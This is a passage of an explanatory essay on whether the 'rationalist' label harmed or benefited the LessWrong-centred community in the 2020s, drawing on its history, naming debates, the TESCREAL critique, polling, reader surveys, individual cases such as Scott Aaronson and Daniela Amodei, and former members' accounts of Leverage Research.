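# Whether "rationalist" became a liability or a niche identity in the 2020s

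## What "rationalist" refers to, and what would count as a liability

The rationalists are a community of writers, programmers, researchers and readers that grew up around LessWrong, a discussion forum opened in 2009, and Slate Star Codex, a blog the psychiatrist Scott Alexander started in 2013. Its members try to reason better, mainly by studying the systematic errors psychologists call cognitive biases and by treating beliefs as probabilities that should change with the evidence. Many of them also think that advanced artificial intelligence could kill everyone, and much of the early writing about that danger appeared on their sites. In the 2020s AI became a mainstream political issue, and people from this small community turned up in AI companies, think tanks and the news. Some called themselves rationalists, while others had dropped the word or never liked it. The question is whether the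 word harmed them or was too little known to matter.

### A short history

Concern about AI came before the rationalist community. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI researcher, ran SL4, a mailing list about machines more intelligent than humans, from about 2001. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, he found his correspondents unable to think in ways he considered obviously rational. He tried and failed to teach them Bayes' theorem, the probability rule for updating a belief on new evidence. He then worked directly on AI safety, made less progress than he wanted, and settled on the longer plan of teaching the reasoning skills that AI safety research needs until there was a culture that could train such researchers without him.

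The Canadian magazine Maisonneuve (2010) contrasted Yudkowsky's outlook with that of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who treated the arrival of superhuman intelligence as inevitable and mostly pleasant. Yudkowsky thought it could end in bliss or disaster depending on who attended to it, and that it would need, in the magazine's words, "a vanguard of rationalists and scientists".

Yudkowsky taught through blog posts. In November 2006 he and the economist Robin Hanson began writing on a group blog, Overcoming Bias, and in early 2009 he used his posts there to start LessWrong. Readers call these essays the Sequences. A commenter in *Should we stop using the term rationalist*, a LessWrong discussion from 2020, summarized their argument: a superhuman AI could easily kill everyone without any malice; preventing that would take people who think clearly about human values and intelligence; and even very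 clever people get confused about both, so somebody has to explain how the confusion arises and how to get out of it. Yudkowsky said that the Singularity Institute, the research nonprofit he had helped to create, grew faster and drew more interesting people once he had explained the basics in these essays. His Harry Potter fan fiction, serialized from 2010 to 2015, brought in many more, including about a quarter of the readers who answered a LessWrong survey in 2013.

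The same commenter recalled that the site gradually attracted people who cared about only some of its subjects, which did not always include AI, and that the core members scattered around 2013. Yudkowsky went back to AI research, much of the social life moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, and the best-known writers left for their own blogs. Alexander's blog became the most important. He took it down in 2020 during a dispute with *The New York Times* and returned in 2021 with a newsletter, Astral Codex Ten. According to *A Brief History of LessWrong*, LessWrong declined so far in 2015 and 2016 that some people declared it dead. It recovered after a team under Oliver Habryka rebuilt it in 2017.

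By then the community had institutions, most of them in Berkeley. The Singularity Institute had become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI safety. The Center for Applied Rationality, which split off from it in 2012, holds workshops on reasoning. Habryka's nonprofit, Lightcone Infrastructure, runs LessWrong and a conference campus called Lighthaven.

### The word and its softer forms

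Philosophers were already using the word "rationalist" when the community adopted it. In philosophy, a rationalist holds, with Descartes, Spinoza and Leibniz, that reason can reach important truths without help from the senses. The usual opposite is an empiricist, who relies on observation, and most of LessWrong's rationalists fit that description better. Kleske (2026) writes in *Rationalists*, a critical primer, that the Enlightenment thinkers trusted human reason, while the newer group regards it as faulty and in need of repair. The shared name still irritates people such as Josh Marshall, who edits the American political site Talking Points Memo. In *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’* (2026), he wondered how the community had "secured exclusive branding rights" to the term.

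The everyday adjective "rational" causes more trouble because it is a compliment. A commenter on *"Aspiring Rationalist" Considered Harmful* pointed out that guitarists and Catholics have some way of telling who belongs, whereas just about everybody tries to think rationally from time to time. By that standard, it is hard to say who isn't a rationalist. To anyone who hears the word this way, a group that calls itself rationalist seems to be calling everyone else irrational.

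For a while the community itself used the word loosely. In the 2020 discussion, another commenter distinguished people who practice a method of truth-seeking from people who belong to a particular social cluster. By this account, Yudkowsky's early essays used "rationalist" for the first group, which would include many scientists who have never visited LessWrong or who dislike it, but over the years the word came to mean the second. People in effective altruism sometimes mark the difference with a capital letter. A commenter on *Distancing EA from rationality is foolish* wrote that someone can dislike the "big R" community and still think it important to be "small-r" rational. The question of liability concerns the capital-R name, because that is the one with a reputation attached.

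Members have complained about the name almost from the beginning. *What's in a name?*, a LessWrong post that asked for alternatives, noted that "rationalist" might presume something its users had not achieved, while "aspiring rationalist" claimed only the goal but was awkward to say. The post that opened the 2020 discussion listed four objections: the name sounds self-aggrandising, it belongs to an older and better-known group, its bearers talk about a great deal besides rationality, and they no longer agree on what it means. The post suggested "aspirationalist", which one reader found surprisingly good despite expecting people to shorten it to "Aspie Rat". *Let's Rename Ourselves The "Metacognitive Movement"* proposed another replacement, but none of these names caught on.

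*I am a rationalist*, an essay by a LessWrong member who had declined the label for most of their life, gives a plausible reason why "aspiring rationalist" didn't stick. Nobody chose the name "rationalist", and it spread largely because outsiders wanted a name for the group. Members who preferred "aspiring rationalist" would have to annoy everyone by correcting them every time. The member decided that refusing the word "rationalist" only caused confusion, since it referred to a recognisable group they plainly belonged to.

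"Rationalist-adjacent" describes someone who shares much of the community's reading, friends or habits without taking its name. People who use it are hedging about whether they belong, while those who call themselves "aspiring" rationalists are being modest about their abilities. Postrationalists, who learned from the community and then rejected part of its outlook, sometimes use their own name as a similar hedge.

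### Neighbouring labels

Journalists and critics often conflate "rationalist" with several other labels, so harm to one of them is easily mistaken for harm to another.

An effective altruist tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort, and may spend a career on malaria or the welfare of farmed chickens without any interest in Bayes' theorem. Effective altruists and rationalists overlap heavily, yet only about a fifth of the LessWrong users who answered a 2016 survey called themselves effective altruists. A longtermist holds the ethical view that the effects of present actions on the far future are among the things that matter most. People can be alarmed by AI without holding that view, because they think it might kill everyone now alive. "Doomer" is a mostly hostile name for someone who thinks AI may well kill everyone. People with no connection to LessWrong can make that forecast,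 and longtime LessWrong users can reject it.

The broadest of these labels is TESCREAL. It stands for transhumanism (the wish to re-engineer humans with technology), extropianism (an early organised form of transhumanism), singularitarianism (the expectation that machine intelligence will bring change too fast for humans to understand), cosmism (a vision of humans merging with technology), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. DAIR's *TESCREAL* credits the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres with coining the term in 2023. The entry is on the website of DAIR, Gebru's research institute.

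Torres made the case for the acronym that June in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, arguing that the seven ideologies grew out of one another from the late 1980s on and that the same individuals shaped several of them. All seven, in Torres's account, look forward to a technological utopia that superhuman AI would deliver. On this view, people who fear AI and people who want it built at full speed disagree but share a worldview. Torres therefore calls anyone linked to more than one of the seven a "TESCREAList", which includes Yudkowsky, Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who regards AI development as a moral obligation, had the word in his Twitter profile for a time.

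Ozy Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, questioned whether the label is informative and objected that it treats very different philosophies as one movement. Torres's history is partly right, since LessWrong recruited some of its first users from Yudkowsky's transhumanist mailing list. But the acronym is nearly useless for measuring how much of a liability "rationalist" is, because it covers both Yudkowsky, who wants to stop the development of superhuman AI, and investors who want to speed it up. Rationalists still took the label personally. Christopher King, in *How to respond to the recent condemnations of the rationalist community*, complained that critics were judging his community as a social phenomenon and showed no interest in its arguments about AI, and he urged fellow members to respond with kindness.

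In his September 2026 column, Marshall groups effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism together as "ERL". He considers the popular versions of all three a mixture of absurd and nonsensical ideas, and writes that the number of AI doomers who come from that world "gives me a lot of pause". He also warns that the absurdity of ERL would not show that AI is fine.

### What would count

A label is a liability when it causes somebody to lose something measurable: money, a post, an audience, or credibility with people they need to persuade. The loss has to come from the label itself, not from the ideas or conduct of the people it describes. Suppose a foundation turns down a research group that studies how AI might escape human control. If the foundation thinks the danger is far-fetched, it would have refused the same proposal from anyone, and the loss comes from the idea. If the group's director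 has mistreated the staff, the loss comes from conduct. The group has lost its grant because of the label only if the foundation likes the work and trusts the director, but does not want to appear beside rationalists in a newspaper. Marshall's pause is a real loss of credibility for somebody, but he attaches it to three names and to the ideas behind them, so "rationalist" can explain only part of it.

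A name can also bring benefits, and any account of its drawbacks has to weigh them. In 2012 the journalist Nitasha Tiku wrote in the *New York Observer* that by branding themselves as rationalists, the LessWrong crowd had made it much harder to write them off as a doomsday cult. *I am a rationalist* concludes that the word conveys a lot of relevant information that would otherwise take effort to spell out.

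A niche identity is one that few people know or few people claim. Surveys can measure both, and the results may differ, since a word can be familiar from the news while hardly anyone applies it to themselves. Being niche is separate from being a liability. Church bell-ringers have a niche identity that does them no harm, while "lobbyist" is a widely known label that a candidate for office wouldn't want. "Teacher" is neither niche nor a liability, and membership in a tiny sect is both for someone whose employer detests the sect. So evidence that most people have never heard of the rationalists doesn't show that the name is harmless, since a single funder who knows it and objects to it can do a great deal of damage.

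For that reason the answer may differ by audience. A word that the general public doesn't recognise can hardly lose anyone a vote. Political and media elites are a much smaller group, and they decide who testifies, who gets quoted and which warnings reach a minister. Marshall, for example, had been "loosely aware" of rationalism for some time but saw no need to learn more until AI safety became front-page news. Insiders, meaning members and the people who work with, date or argue with them, know the word well and use it as shorthand. One participant in the 2020 discussion used it with a girlfriend and online friends but would never have introduced themselves that way to a stranger. The name could therefore be unknown to voters, embarrassing in a legislature and helpful in getting a job in Berkeley.

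### Four questions for each case

The name's effect is easier to judge in individual cases than in general. The same four questions apply to each case: which word people used, whether the person concerned or somebody else used it, what harm or benefit it brought, and what would probably have happened without it.

The exact word matters because an attack on "doomers" or "effective altruists" is weak evidence about "rationalist". The speaker matters too, because a name works differently when a person chooses it than when an opponent applies it to them. A hostile columnist and a major donor also differ greatly in how much harm they can do. Harms and benefits are sometimes documented, as in a withdrawn grant or a published reason for resigning.

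The hardest question is what would have happened without the label, and no document settles it. People who take the name tend to hold unusual views about AI, state them bluntly and have friends who do the same, and any of these could put off a funder or a journalist by itself. The community also gave its members much of what they had to lose. Yudkowsky set out to produce AI safety researchers, and a researcher who learned the subject on LessWrong and found work through friends there might have had no career in the field without the rationalists. Imagining that researcher with the same history but without the label can therefore give the opposite answer from imagining them without any association with the community.

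Counting only the visible losses would make the name look safer than it is, because many losses go unseen. A donor who stays away seldom explains why, and a member who drops the word early may escape a penalty that nobody then observes. On the other hand, critics without the word "rationalist" would have found another. Torres and Gebru coined their own term, as did Marshall. If the community had succeeded in renaming itself in 2009, much of the hostility might have moved to the new name.

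The best available evidence comes from cases that nearly isolate the effect of the label. A person may change only the label and keep the same views. Two people, one inside the community and one in a university department with no ties to it, may issue the same warning about AI and be received differently. A funder may say outright that it based its decision on reputation, not doubts about the work. None of these cases rules out every other explanation, so a conclusion about any one person can be no firmer than "probably".

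## Who knows the word, who claims it and who avoids it

Few Americans seem to know that the rationalists exist. No well-known national poll has asked about them, so the best guide is polling on effective altruism, which shares many of their members and critics and has had much more press. Only one or two in a hundred American adults have some idea what that term means. Readers of Astral Codex Ten know the word "rationalist", but only about one in eight call themselves one without qualification.

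### What the public recognises

The polling comes from Rethink Priorities, a think tank that does research for charities and funders, many of them in the effective altruism movement. The first wave of its *Pulse* project surveyed 4,890 US adults between July and September 2024, and the second surveyed about 5,600 between February and April 2025. Both times the researchers adjusted the answers to match the adult population in age, sex, income, race, education, region and party.

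In each wave about 12% of adults claimed to have heard of effective altruism, but most of them were probably mistaken. Respondents first picked the terms they knew from a list. Those who picked effective altruism had to say whether they had at least a basic understanding of it and, if so, explain it in their own words. Definitions copied from the internet didn't count. Less than 1% of adults met a stringent standard, which required an unambiguous reference to a core idea, such as doing as much good as possible through charity or a career, or to a person or scandal linked with the movement. Between 1% and 2% met a more permissive standard, which accepted vaguer answers that still alluded to the core ideas.

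The list also included "globally neutral advocacy", a term Rethink Priorities had made up as a decoy. About 8% of adults said they had heard of it, compared with 5% for the real term "longtermism". People apparently pick a name because they recognise the words in it. Readers who commented on *Pulse 2024*, a summary of the first wave, noticed another likely case. The Humane League, a farm-animal charity, ranked as the best known of the charities linked to effective altruism, probably because respondents were thinking of the Humane Society, though one reader suspected they had the band The Human League in mind.

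A pollster who asked about "rationalists" would face a worse version of this problem. The word is in the dictionary and in introductory philosophy courses, so many people would truthfully say they had heard it without having heard of LessWrong. To distinguish them from people who know of the community, the pollster would have to ask respondents to explain the term in their own words.

Prominent figures in the movement were no better known than its name. When Rethink Priorities asked about an invented person, Jim Spacer, about 2% of adults claimed to know of him. About as many claimed to know of William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, or Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*. Yudkowsky works on a subject close to Bostrom's and would probably have had a similar result. In the 2025 wave, 62% of adults knew of OpenAI, 18% of Sam Altman, and 20% of Sam Bankman-Fried,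 who promoted effective altruism and ran FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022.

The figure for effective altruism is probably too high for the rationalists in early 2025, since they never had the kind of publicity that Bankman-Fried's fraud trial brought to effective altruism. Yet Rethink Priorities found no reliable rise in awareness of effective altruism after FTX collapsed, so a scandal can evidently get heavy coverage without the public learning the name of the movement behind it. AI has been in the news far more since the second wave, and both names may be better known by late 2026, though almost no one knew them to begin with.

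National averages also understate awareness among the people who matter most to whether the label is a liability. Awareness of effective altruism rose with income and education, peaked between the ages of 25 and 45, and was two to three times as common among men as among women. Rethink Priorities' work at elite American universities suggests that awareness there could average over 10%, and the organization expects awareness among young people who work in Silicon Valley to be well above the national figure too. Future legislative staff, journalists and AI researchers come disproportionately from those places.

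### What people think once they know

Most people who had heard of effective altruism liked it. In 2024, 70% of those who met the permissive standard for having heard of it were positive and 22% were negative. Among those who met the stringent standard, 51% were positive and 38% were negative. Rethink Priorities also gave people who hadn't heard of the movement a short description that mentioned cost-effective charities, global poverty, factory farming and AI. Of this group, 64% reacted positively and 9% negatively.

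One reader of *Pulse 2024* concluded from this that the more people know about effective altruism, the less they like it. The researchers disagreed. Their two standards measured how sure they were that a respondent had come across the movement, so someone could meet the stringent standard and still be badly misinformed. The groups were also small, with 39 people meeting the stringent standard and another 34 meeting only the permissive one. Anyone who connected the movement with FTX met the stringent standard. Nine people did so, and all nine disliked effective altruism, making up more than half of its critics in the sample.

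By 2025 the difference between the two groups had mostly gone, with 65% to 70% positive and 20% to 28% negative. But among the stringently aware, people who had heard of FTX gave effective altruism an average rating of 4.4, compared with 5.6 from people who hadn't. Those who knew of the exchange may have differed in other ways, since people who follow financial news may be more cynical about philanthropy in general. Still, this is about the best available measurement of how a scandal can affect the name of a neighbouring movement, and it shows damage among very few people.

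These opinions are a poor guide to what the public would think of rationalists. The description Rethink Priorities used is mostly about helping people and animals, which is hard to object to. A fair description of the rationalists would have to say that they study errors in human reasoning and that many of them expect AI to kill everyone. Nobody can infer how the public would react to that from answers to a question about charity.

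There is better evidence on the rationalists' ideas. In the first wave, Rethink Priorities offered adults three views of AI development. They agreed most that AI could pose a significant danger to humanity and needs research, oversight, regulation or even a pause, and they tended to reject the view that development should go as fast as possible. Republicans and Democrats gave the risk similar importance. It ranked in the bottom half of ten causes, and 60% of people reported fairly low daily worry about AI. But a large part of the public had come to agree with something close to the rationalists' main warning without knowing who they were, so the name can't have been much of an obstacle, at least among voters.

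### Testing names on strangers

The same organisation ran three pilot experiments on how names and descriptions change people's opinion of a cause. None tested the name "rationalist", but the second came close to separating the effect of a label from the effect of the idea behind it. The researchers randomly assigned about 2,100 US adults to three groups. One group rated only names, such as "effective altruism" or "existential security", another rated only descriptions, and the third saw both together.

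Most names shown alone were rated lower than descriptions of the same ideas, largely because people who don't know what a name means tend to rate it neutrally. The exceptions were phrases that explain themselves, such as "effective giving". "Existential security" did relatively badly alone, but people rated it more favourably when they read that it meant protecting civilisation from pandemics, nuclear war and dangerous technology. Longtermism did badly in all three groups, including the one that read about its concern for the distant future without seeing the word. A new name might have helped existential security, but it would have done little for longtermism, because people disliked the idea as well.

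In another of the experiments, about 1,200 British adults rated several causes, presented with names and descriptions, on a seven-point scale. AI safety averaged 6.00, global catastrophic risk reduction 5.95, effective giving 5.65, and longtermism, the lowest, 4.75. The researchers estimated that about 78% of people would rate AI safety above longtermism, although much of the practical work that longtermists recommend is AI safety.

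The remaining experiment tested mild and provocative descriptions of the same causes on about 1,400 US adults. For AI, the mild version was about making the technology safe through research and regulation, and the provocative one mentioned human extinction. Provocative versions were generally less popular, though the gap varied widely by cause and disappeared for pandemic preparedness.

Participants in the British experiment rated several causes side by side, which probably encouraged comparisons they wouldn't make in ordinary life, and the researchers cautioned against relying too heavily on pilot results. Their findings about insiders may be just as useful. Before publishing, they set up six questions on Manifold, a prediction market popular with rationalists, about which names the public had preferred. The market got four wrong. For example, traders wrongly expected the British to like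 "effective altruism" better than "global catastrophic risk reduction" and "effective giving" better than "AI safety". The rationalists' long-running arguments over what to call themselves rest on similar guesses about which names the public will like, and nobody has tested "aspirationalist" on strangers.

Somebody who wants public support for AI regulation can talk about "AI safety", a name that people like and roughly understand, without mentioning a movement at all. Leaving out "rationalist" with this audience needn't be evasive, since the word would only have to be explained.

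### Who claims the name

The rationalists have no membership roll, so estimates of who claims the name come from two reader surveys. Volunteers have run the LessWrong census on and off since 2009, and Scott Alexander surveys the readers of his blog and now his newsletter. The table shows how many people answered each survey, with a dash where there is no figure.

| Year | LessWrong census | Slate Star Codex / Astral Codex Ten survey |
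|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 166 | – |
| 2011 | 1,090 | – |
| 2012 | 1,195 | – |
| 2013 | 1,636 | – |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 649 |
| 2016 | 3,083 | – |
| 2017 | about 300 | 5,500 |
| 2018 | – | 8,077 |
| 2019 | – | 8,171 |
| 2020 | 61 | 8,043 |
| 2022 | 186 | 7,341 |
| 2023 | 558 | – |
| 2024 | 279 | 5,982 |
| 2025 | – | 5,975 |

The response counts in the LessWrong column depend heavily on publicity, so they don't show that the community nearly died out. According to *2022 Survey Results*, 172 of that year's 186 responses arrived in the first week. The organiser blamed the 2024 drop largely on a busy December that left less time for promotion. Alexander's survey is steadier because every subscriber gets an email about it. Its turnout still fell by about a quarter between *SSC Survey Results 2019* and *ACX Survey Results 2025*, which could reflect less interest in the community or less willingness to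 fill in long questionnaires.

In his early 2025 survey, Alexander asked readers, "Do you identify as a Less Wronger or 'rationalist'?" Of those who answered, 700 (12.7%) said yes, 2,396 (43.6%) said "sorta" and 2,397 (43.6%) said no. An older version of the question used "aspiring rationalist" instead of "rationalist", so the more modest name seems to have fallen out of use even in Alexander's own questionnaire.

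The share who say yes has hardly moved. In *Some Clarifications On Rationalist Blogging* (2019), Alexander put it at 13% of the blog's commenters. The comparison is rough because commenters aren't the same as readers in general. Still, the fight with *The New York Times*, the FTX collapse and the arrival of ChatGPT all came between the two figures, and one might have expected a bigger change if the name had become a serious embarrassment or a badge of foresight. However, the later survey would miss readers who were embarrassed enough to leave altogether.

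People can decline the name without disliking those who use it. In his 2017 questionnaire, reported in *SSC Survey 2017 Results* (2017), Alexander asked readers separately which communities they belonged to and what they thought of the rationalist community. In 2019 he wrote that almost none of the rationalists he knew in person commented on his blog, and that a blog by a rationalist is not necessarily "a rationalist blog", just as a blog by a Christian is not necessarily a Christian one. Someone who reads him for his articles on psychiatry or housing has no particular reason to adopt any label.

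LessWrong's own users are keener on the word. In the 2023 census, 473 people rated how strongly they identified as a rationalist, from 1 to 7. The average was 5.4, and nearly four in five chose 5 or higher. "Effective altruist" and "longtermist" each averaged 4.0, and "good person" averaged 4.8. Some users also see rationality as a community they belong to. When the organiser asked for the most important community in their lives, 33 wrote in some form of rationality, compared with 40 for family and 16 for effective altruism.

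The overlap with effective altruism is harder to track over time. The share of LessWrong respondents who called themselves effective altruists rose from about a fifth in 2016 to about 40% (74 of 186) in 2022. The next two censuses offered "sorta" as an answer. In those, 28% said yes in 2023 and 26% in 2024, and roughly another third chose "sorta" each time. The samples were small and the question kept changing, so the apparent rise and fall may not be real. Among Alexander's readers in 2025, 11.9% said they were effective altruists and 33.5% said "sorta", so they were about as willing to call themselves effective altruists as rationalists.

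These surveys also give some idea of the benefits of belonging. In 2024, 34 of the 268 people who answered the question had found a job or an employee through the LessWrong community at least once, and 17 more thought it might have helped. About one in eleven had dated somebody they met there. People have to weigh outsiders' disapproval against these benefits, which are substantial for those who work in AI safety and close to zero for the average newsletter reader.

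In 2023, 84% of members thought LessWrong's effect on the world had been good, but their average likelihood of recommending it to a friend or colleague was only 6.1 on a ten-point scale. Some may be embarrassed by it, and others may doubt that their colleagues want to read long posts on decision theory. When members were asked in a jokey section of the 2022 census whether LessWrong is a cult, 10% said yes and 27% said maybe. In 2024 some members named the site's reputation among the things they liked least, but insularity and too much AI content seem to have bothered members more.

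All these figures come from people who chose to answer, and the invitations affect who does. *2023 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2023) first invited readers who "identify as a LessWronger", then also welcomed lurkers, fans of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story and veterans of rationalist Tumblr. More than half of the 2024 respondents had taken an earlier census, and 27% had written a post that made LessWrong's front page. The organiser refused to believe that this described the site's users. The high scores for "rationalist" on LessWrong therefore come from the core of the community, and casual readers would surely lower them.

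In *2025 Unofficial LW Community Census Request for Comments* (2025), the organiser asked for questions from the wider "diaspora", including postrationalists, forecasters and effective altruists. The invitation that followed, *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025), also welcomed people who might say they were only "rationalist adjacent", adding that they would make a fantastic control group.

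How niche the identity looks depends on who counts as a rationalist. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey*, a comparison with the American public, uses Alexander's readers as a reasonable approximation of "the rationalist community", although Alexander had warned in 2019 that treating his comment section and the community as the same thing would leave everybody confused. Only one in eight of his readers identifies as a rationalist without qualification. A much larger group answers "sorta", and no survey has recorded their reasons.

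### Friends of the community who decline the name

Razib Khan, a writer on genetics, got to know many Bay Area rationalists in the late 2000s and still counts many of them as friends, but he keeps some distance from "self-described rationalists" in *“Rationalists” are the worst, except for all the alternatives*. He disagrees with them about marketing and groupthink, was sceptical when some of them defended polyamory as the rational choice, and relies less than they do on deliberate analysis in running his own life. Calling himself a rationalist would suggest more agreement than there is.

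A milder case appears in the comments on Scott Aaronson's blog. A reader named Harald enjoys Alexander's writing and would gladly go to a rationalist gathering nearby. When a friend with no connection to the movement called him "Rationalism-adjacent", he wasn't offended, but his reaction was "who, me?" He finds the name silly because hundreds of millions of people outside the group could fairly claim it, and he asked why the group didn't go further and call itself "The Good People".

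Aaronson is the most useful case because he changed his mind about the word and explained why. He is a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, known for his work on quantum computing theory. In June 2025 he attended LessOnline, a blogging conference at Lighthaven, the rationalists' campus in Berkeley. He writes in *Guess I'm A Rationalist Now* that he told Alexander there that he was ready to become a rationalist after years of being "coy", and asked whether there was an initiation ritual. Alexander replied that Aaronson had already been initiated a decade earlier, then corrected this to two decades.

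He had several reasons for holding back. Fifteen years earlier he had shared the rationalists' interests and most of their opinions, but he couldn't understand why they were so obsessed with superhuman AI when there were many other science-fiction dangers. Events changed his mind, and he now spends some of his time on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He thinks that, if anything, the rationalists' biggest mistake about AI was expecting it too late and assuming it would take more new ideas than it did.

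The rationalists' way of life also put Aaronson off. He pictured people in their twenties who lived in group houses and experimented with sex and psychedelics, whereas he was a married professor with two children in ordinary schools. By 2025 many of them had children as well, and at a session on parenting he met people who shared his worries about screens and mathematics lessons. The group had also seemed to him somewhat like a cult, because Yudkowsky taught in parables and told a chosen few that the fate of the world depended on them. But at the conference Aaronson saw people argue with Yudkowsky as they would with anyone else.

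Aaronson said his deepest reason for avoiding the name was fear that people whose approval he wanted, including academic colleagues and strangers on the internet, would sneer at him. For years he looked for an account of the community's appeal so reasonable that nobody could mock it. He says he stopped minding only after years of psychological struggle and after his own place in the world had become more solid. Sheon Han, in Asterisk's *Rat Traps*, has remarked on the embarrassment of merely reading the rationalists.

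In his case, almost nothing but the label changed, since he says that all his beliefs stayed the same. Practically the first thing he did as a declared rationalist was argue with Alexander and others about whether the fact that a brain can't be copied like software might be a clue to consciousness. He thought this was his biggest disagreement with the group, and he suspected that he wanted to prove he was still independent.

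There is no sign that the name harmed Aaronson. The objections in his comment section were mild. A few readers found the term confusing, one called Yudkowsky a self-crowned guru, and another worried about toddlers at a conference with a reputation for drugs. Aaronson answered the complaint about the term by saying that he hadn't invented it and that he dislikes people who try to score points by refusing to use accepted names. He mostly gained company, much of which he already enjoyed. Edan Maor, a reader who had identified as a rationalist since about 2012 and lived in Israel, far from the Bay Area, wrote that Aaronson's growing warmth towards the community had reassured him that he wasn't crazy.

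Aaronson's years of coyness probably hadn't protected him much. A *New Yorker* profile of the monarchist blogger Curtis Yarvin had recently quoted Aaronson as an example of the "bloggers associated with the rationalist movement" who had tried to argue with Yarvin in good faith. The same passage called him "an eminent computer scientist." The association was thus public before he joined the movement, and it did no visible harm to someone with his reputation.

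Aaronson's example offers little reassurance to a doctoral student, because he has tenure and adopted the name only when ridicule could no longer do him much harm. Before then, fear of ridicule kept him, a sympathetic and well-known scientist, from saying openly that he belonged. The rationalists lost more from this than he did, since they went without his public endorsement through years when, as he recalls, he thought hostile coverage might destroy them. Younger academics who feel the same fear will mostly keep quiet about it, so they can't be counted.

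### "EA-adjacent"

Daniela Amodei, by contrast, distanced herself from a different label, effective altruism. She is the president of Anthropic, the AI company she founded with her brother Dario and several colleagues from OpenAI. In a March 2025 interview with *Wired*, she said that she was no expert on effective altruism and didn't identify with the term, which struck her as outdated.

Effective altruists had trouble reconciling Daniela Amodei's remarks about the movement with her ties to it. Her husband, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded Open Philanthropy, for years the movement's largest funder, and had recently joined Anthropic. The company's early investors included Bankman-Fried and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Open Philanthropy. Critics on the movement's forum accused Anthropic of being less than candid. They complained that Amodei had talked about the movement as if she had seen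 it only from a distance, though most people would grant that she is free to decide what she calls herself.

She had more reason for caution than Aaronson did. As president of Anthropic, she spoke for its employees and investors, while he was a professor speaking for himself, and in early 2025 "effective altruism" still reminded many journalists of FTX. The general public can't have been her main concern, because Rethink Priorities ran its second survey at about the time of the interview and found that hardly any respondents could explain what effective altruism was. If the name was a danger to Anthropic, it was because of how officials, business customers and reporters might react, and they could look up her connections in a few minutes. A denial doesn't remove the association for these people, and it gives them a new reason for distrust.

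It's hard to say how the remark affected Anthropic, since there is no evidence that it lost or gained the company any customers. It did visibly lose the company some goodwill among effective altruists, from whom it had recruited and raised money. The episode is only indirect evidence about "rationalist", because she was talking about effective altruism. The two names don't carry the same stigma, and some effective altruists would like a cleaner separation from the rationalists to protect their own reputation.

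"EA-adjacent", the counterpart of "rationalist-adjacent", falls between Aaronson's declaration and Amodei's disavowal. The description is often accurate. When Alexander asked his readers on an anonymous form whether they were effective altruists, a third answered "sorta", though they had nothing to gain by hedging. A biologist who gives to malaria charities but finds talk of the far future tiresome is adjacent in this sense.

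"EA-adjacent" is less innocent when it comes from somebody tied to the movement by salary, grants or marriage, and so many such people use it that it has become something of a joke among effective altruists. A reporter who asks an AI policy adviser about effective altruism usually wants to know who pays the adviser and whose arguments the adviser has absorbed, and learns neither from "EA-adjacent". An adviser who named the funder and didn't use the label would tell the reporter more, and would be in less trouble if somebody else published the connection first.

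## Former members' accounts and the Zizian killings

People who avoid the word "rationalist" often keep the friends and most of the ideas. Former members who left publicly tended to criticise the community and say little about its name. In the best-known accounts, from 2021 and 2022, they turned against the organisations they had worked for or a way of thinking they had shared. The Zizians, who had already broken with the community, did more damage to the name's reputation once reporters traced the group, and the six deaths linked to it, back to the Bay Area rationalists.

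### Leverage Research

Leverage Research, an independent Bay Area research organisation led by Geoff Anders, hoped to save the world with a better theory of psychology. Zoe Curzi, who had worked there, published an account of it in autumn 2021. Jessica Taylor quoted much of it soon afterwards in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021). According to Curzi, the plan relied on "highly moldable young people self-transforming into Elon Musks" through "debugging", sessions in which a trainer helped people find and change their own beliefs and motives. Trainers often lived with the people they debugged, or made decisions about their funding, and nobody debugged a superior. Within months of Curzi's arrival, a supervisor told her privately that Anders was probably the best philosopher who had ever lived, better than Kant. She listed trauma symptoms and wrote that she needed years to trust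 her own judgment again.

People from Leverage later gave similar descriptions to Ozy Brennan, whose *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* appeared in the magazine Asterisk in August 2025. Researchers drew charts of their own minds and practised "belief reporting", which meant resolving to tell the truth and then saying what they "really" believed. Someone who reported in a moment of irritation that they didn't love their partner could end up leaving the partner. Researchers also came to think that mental processes could pass between people through facial expressions and other subtle cues. They called these processes "demons", at first as a metaphor. By the end, rival factions were using occult rituals against each other, and colleagues had to take one another's beliefs about magic into account even when deciding whose turn it was to fetch the groceries.

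Others had better experiences. Olli Payne attended a workshop in June 2018, found the tools "incredibly useful" and went to work for Paradigm, an affiliated organisation, in August 2019. By then the period others describe as the worst was nearly over. Brennan's interviewees said that some research groups stayed fairly normal to the end, especially those with practical aims, such as one that developed a cryptocurrency. The interviewees didn't blame any single wrongdoer. One former employee praised Anders for closing the original organisation when he realised that running it was beyond his abilities.

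It was also unclear whether Leverage counted as rationalist. Aella, a writer well known in the community, commented that established rationalist communities had excellent norms against this sort of thing, and that the trouble usually came from a strong leader with an isolated group and new norms. Many rationalists kept their distance from Leverage. Brennan writes that at rationalist parties its employees had to justify or apologise for their work, so they went to fewer, which isolated them further. Curzi's complaint was against Leverage and its leadership, so rationalists who had never liked Leverage could read it without feeling accused.

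### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center for Applied Rationality

Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, thought Aella was plainly wrong. She wrote that most of what people held against Leverage had also happened in roughly the same years around MIRI and CFAR, neither of which could be dismissed as a fringe organisation.

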